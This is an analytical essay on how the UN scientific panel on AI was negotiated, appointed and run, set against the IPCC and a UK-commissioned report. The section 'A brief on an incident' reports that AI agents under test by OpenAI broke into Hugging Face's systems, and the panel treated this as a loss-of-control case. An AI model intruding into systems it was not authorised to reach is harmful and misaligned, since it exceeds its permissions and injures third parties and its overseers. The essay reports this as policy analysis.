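Morse and colleagues departed from the IPCC's consensus rule largely because AI changes so fast and a yearly report leaves little time for negotiation. They link speed to approval, a connection the Report's founders never made in public. But they still concluded that governments should vote on the text, under a quicker rule.

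### Seven months of drafts

Governments agreed in September 2024 to create a panel but left its rules for later. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which began in January 2025 and went through six published texts before the resolution, according to the timetable on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page.

| Date in 2025 | Text | Who chooses the experts | What governments do afterwards |
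|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Elements paper | A selection committee, after open nominations | Discuss the findings at a Global Dialogue on AI |
| 19 March | Zero draft | The Secretary-General appoints 20; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | The same |
| 15 May | First revision | A committee of 20, half elected by governments and half appointed by the Secretary-General | Meet twice a year as a "Plenary on AI" to discuss the panel's work |
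| 4 June | Second revision | The Secretary-General proposes a closed list of 40; the Assembly appoints them | Hold one dialogue a year with the panel in the Assembly |
| 24 June | Third revision | The same, with at most two experts of one nationality | Hold up to two dialogues a year |
| 17 July | Fourth revision | The same, with at most two from one employer or institution instead | The same |
| 26 August | Resolution | The same, with both limits | The same |

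From the start, negotiators planned for a panel of independent experts. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised the first consultations, called for experts chosen on scientific merit and did not mention government approval of their work. Under the zero draft, the 20 appointed experts would oversee every publication, and even the 40 advisers elected by the Assembly would serve in a personal capacity.

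The first revision of the draft resolution came closest to giving governments a plenary. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by a civil society project, describes a Plenary on AI that would have been a permanent body under the General Assembly. It would have elected half of the appointment committee, discussed the panel's work and given it "input". These powers fall well short of approving a text, but a standing body of governments that met twice a year could later have asked for more.

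The next draft, issued less than three weeks later, dropped the proposed Plenary on AI and the appointment committee. In a covering letter of 4 June, published by the United Nations (2025), the two lead negotiators wrote that they had based this draft on governments' edits and on "bridging proposals" for points of disagreement. Some governments had probably objected to the plenary and the committee, but the published drafts do not show which governments or why.

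The wording changed too. The zero draft had called for "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field", a clause that the International Chamber of Commerce reprinted with its comments (ICC, 2025). By June, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) had replaced this clause with a list of principles to guide the panel, including independence and scientific credibility. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the previous draft had not stated these principles explicitly.

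The rule on conflicts of interest nearly became voluntary. The zero draft required candidates to disclose their interests, but the second revision only encouraged them to do so. In the third revision, negotiators restored the requirement and barred UN employees from membership.

On 17 July, Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and her Spanish counterpart sent out what they called the final draft under a silence procedure, which meant that it would stand unless a government objected by one o'clock the next day (Chan Valverde, 2025). The resolution differs from that draft, so the bargaining must have continued. The fourth revision had dropped a promise to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations, and the resolution restored it. Governments argued until the end about who would sit on the panel, but none of the late changes gave them power over what the panel wrote.

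### The rules in the resolution

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN Panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. The list must reflect expertise, different disciplines, and a balance of regions and genders.

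The members elect two co-chairs, of whom one must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. They can also elect as many as three vice-chairs. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures.

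The panel writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, along with thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. It may not cover military uses of AI. Its co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". They also present the yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution set up as a forum for governments and others.

The resolution contains no clause under which governments approve, adopt or accept a report. The secretariat has since stated in the United Nations' *FAQ* that the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval".

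Governments' nominees to the Report's advisory panel read drafts and can have their disagreement noted, but the resolution does not provide for governments to do either with the UN Panel's text.

| | IPCC | The Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Elected by governments | One Chair, whom the UK commissioned | Two co-chairs, elected by the members |
| Choice of authors | A working group's Bureau | The Chair | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
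| Governments' comments on drafts | Several rounds | Through nominees | No provision |
| A government's dissent in print | Footnote or record of the session | A nominee's note | No provision |
| Government approval | Line by line, for summaries | None | None |

Governments have other influence over the UN Panel. The Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether to continue the panel in its present form, and it will appoint new members when the first members' terms end in February 2029. The panel also relies on voluntary contributions, which must be public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, paid for or otherwise supported its first report. A government that disliked a finding could not change its wording, but it could stop contributing or vote to end the panel. Members who want the work to continue may consider this as they write.

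### The vote of February 2026

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered the open call. On 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 candidates by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026)).

The United States, which had let the resolution pass without a vote six months earlier, now called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". An American diplomat also complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Philippine newspaper the Inquirer. Even so, the United States has two of the panel's 40 members, as do China and Germany. No other country has more than one.

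Ukraine had a narrower objection, to the expert nominated by Russia. Its delegate said that this expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Assembly could only vote on the list as a whole, so Ukraine abstained.

In the Assembly, unlike at the IPCC, the United States could ask for a vote and lose it. A UN plenary on AI could therefore have avoided the IPCC's deadlocks by using a different decision rule. With a two-thirds rule like the Oxford one, it could have approved a summary over American objections, though the approval would then be weak evidence that the United States accepted the findings.

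Britain, which had published the Report's rules in 2024, voted in favour. Its delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. The UN Panel's first report describes how often its members met but not how they settle disagreements.

### Four months to a first report

The members met for the first time on 3 March 2026, elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs, and published a preliminary report on 1 July, 17 weeks later. The Report's team had needed 29 weeks for its interim report. At the launch, according to a United Nations transcript, Ressa said the members had written the text "in about a month and a half".

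Bengio described the panel's method to the Assembly on 19 June, in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members formed seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and any member could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. After meeting for three days in Madrid in April, they added a small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. It made urgent decisions about the text, and its meetings were open to every member. Each working group had a facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no more say than other members. Nobody had the power to decide the final wording, which clause 17 of the Report's rules gives to its Chair.

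The resulting report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) runs to 46 pages before its references. It represents a "broad consensus" among the members, none of whom has to endorse every point. Ressa told the Assembly that agreement between people from different countries had been surprisingly easy, but that "consensus has a cost". She said that forty scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that readers should treat the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

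According to Ressa, scientists did this softening on their own, because the most contested findings needed the most negotiation, though people usually blame governments for it. She had helped to write the report she was introducing, and had an interest in making readers think that the full picture was worse. Still, any large group that has to agree on a text will plausibly drop its boldest sentences, whoever appointed its members. A single Chair avoids this problem, which is a better argument for clause 17 than speed.

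The preliminary report also seems to have had little outside review. The members call it a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", and Bengio told the Assembly that they might later set up a mechanism for this. The Report's second edition, by contrast, had dozens of outside reviewers. The UN Panel therefore dropped both the IPCC's rounds of review and its plenary, at least for its first publication.

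Governments noticed some of the gaps. At the June briefing, before governments had received the text, the EU's delegate asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest and how it decided between scientists who disagreed. Uruguay, speaking for a group of developing countries and China, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Bengio said at the launch that recommendations would make the panel's work very political.

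The preliminary report stays close to that line but sometimes tests it. It calls a UN-based platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and says that a balanced approach to governance would combine binding laws with voluntary measures. American delegates, who had told the UN five months earlier to keep to its core missions, would probably not have approved the sentence about the platform.

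### A brief on an incident

The panel's members published their first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. It assessed an incident from that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The members issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", a UN label for a text released before official editing, so that it would be ready for the week when world leaders gathered in New York.

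In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that three conditions for a loss of control had come together in an incident outside a laboratory: an AI system with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it to. The members distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not conclude from the uncertainty that more capable agents would stay controllable.

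The brief is the UN's counterpart to the Report's Key Updates and is more topical than either of the two published so far. Like the first Key Update, it could not have been issued as an IPCC Technical Paper. Line-by-line approval would have been hard to arrange in the few weeks available, and the United States might have objected to a text about an American company's failure.

The panel chose the subject itself. In July, its members had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures among the subjects they planned to cover in briefs, but they began with loss of control, the risk most closely associated with Bengio. The incident was a good reason to change the order, and the panel would have looked slow if it had ignored it. But people who already thought the UN Panel gave too much space to its leading members' concerns will not have been reassured.

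### Two reports and one Bengio

Pouget and colleagues wanted their two reports to be coordinated, for example by sharing some advisers or staff, but not so closely that the UN could slow or compromise the scientists' report. Bengio now chairs one and co-chairs the other. This should help the two teams avoid contradicting each other by accident. It also means the reports are not fully independent checks on each other, so a minister who finds the same conclusion in both should not count it as two separate opinions.

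The preliminary report cites the second edition of the Report and its first Key Update, and uses the Report's phrase "evidence dilemma". Sharing a phrase is harmless, and with six weeks to write, the members had good reason to use an existing review. Bengio is also unlikely to have simply transferred his conclusions from the Report, because the other 39 members could outvote him.

The Report's team had already narrowed the scope of the second edition, leaving subjects such as environmental impacts and privacy for the UN to cover. The UN Panel took up much of this. Two of its seven working groups dealt with the environment and human rights, and its members named the lack of standard measurements of AI's environmental footprint as one of the main gaps in the evidence. The UN now also covers the human rights questions that the Irish nominee had found missing from the 2024 interim report.

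However, the second edition came out nine days before the UN Panel had any members and five months before it published anything. During those five months, neither the Report nor the Panel provided a current assessment of the subjects the Report had dropped.

The division is also one-sided, since the Report's team gave up subjects to the UN and the UN Panel gave up none in return. The Panel's preliminary report covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and the control of AI agents, and its first brief is about the kind of risk that the Report kept. The main remaining differences are that the Report is several times longer, draws on more outside reviewers and has a narrower focus. Pouget and colleagues had imagined one slow report that governments owned and one fast report that scientists owned. Governments instead have two fast reports by scientists, and nobody is writing a slow one that governments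 own.

### What the UN's choice means for the three explanations

The UN's negotiators could read the Report's first full edition before they saw a zero draft, and they may have borrowed from it, so their choices are not independent evidence about how to design an AI panel. But they had different constraints from Britain's, and they kept several features that the Report lacks: a universal mandate, regional balance, two chairs and compulsory disclosure of interests.

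The UN's choices give some support to the idea that the Report departs from IPCC procedures for the sake of speed. The UN also wanted yearly reports and short briefs, and the IPCC's formal steps take about 25 weeks, too long for the 17 weeks between the panel's first meeting and its first report. But governments had created that deadline by fixing the first Global Dialogue for July 2026 and appointing the members only in February. They also removed the zero draft's language about rapid advances and still did not add government approval. The UN Panel met its deadline with two co-chairs and members from 37 countries. This confirms that speed does not explain the Report's single Chair, and suggests that it does not explain the Report's loose rules on the diversity of its writers either.

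Weak scientific agreement is a less convincing explanation. Forty experts, including Americans, Chinese, a Russian and an Iranian, agreed on a text about many of the same disputed subjects as the Report's. They did so partly by keeping it general and by listing questions on which they could not draw confident conclusions, such as the effect of AI on jobs. The text is still a joint description of the disagreement, and the experts produced it without needing to give one person the final say. Their agreement is weaker evidence about government approval, because governments may be unable to agree even when scientists who work for them can do so in a personal capacity.

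The UN evidence is mixed on whether governments were left out for political convenience. Britain had no assembly of governments available, but that difficulty did not apply in New York, where negotiators removed a plenary from their draft. However, the UN took almost 17 months from deciding to create a panel to appointing its members, while Britain took three months to do the equivalent, so avoiding a universal negotiation did save Britain a great deal of time. Negotiators also removed the Plenary on AI in a compromise draft, which suggests that leaving governments out of the work was the easiest thing for governments to agree on.

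Governments could agree to give up control over the panel's assessment because little depended on its text. The fourth revision of the draft resolution would have had them negotiate a declaration on AI governance, which might have drawn on the panel's findings. The final resolution replaced that negotiation with consultations on "common understandings". As with the Report, governments gave up control over an assessment that was not tied to any binding rules.

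The negotiations also suggest that distrust among developing countries was a motive, which none of the three explanations covers. Ressa told the Assembly that independence had been contentious in the talks, and that developing countries understood best what it meant to depend on systems they had not built and could not inspect. The negotiator for a group of 134 developing countries had asked whether science could stay independent of both politics and the AI industry. Bolin had wanted governments to take part in the IPCC as a way to overcome a similar distrust. The UN Panel instead includes scientists from developing countries as authors and gives their governments no say over the text.
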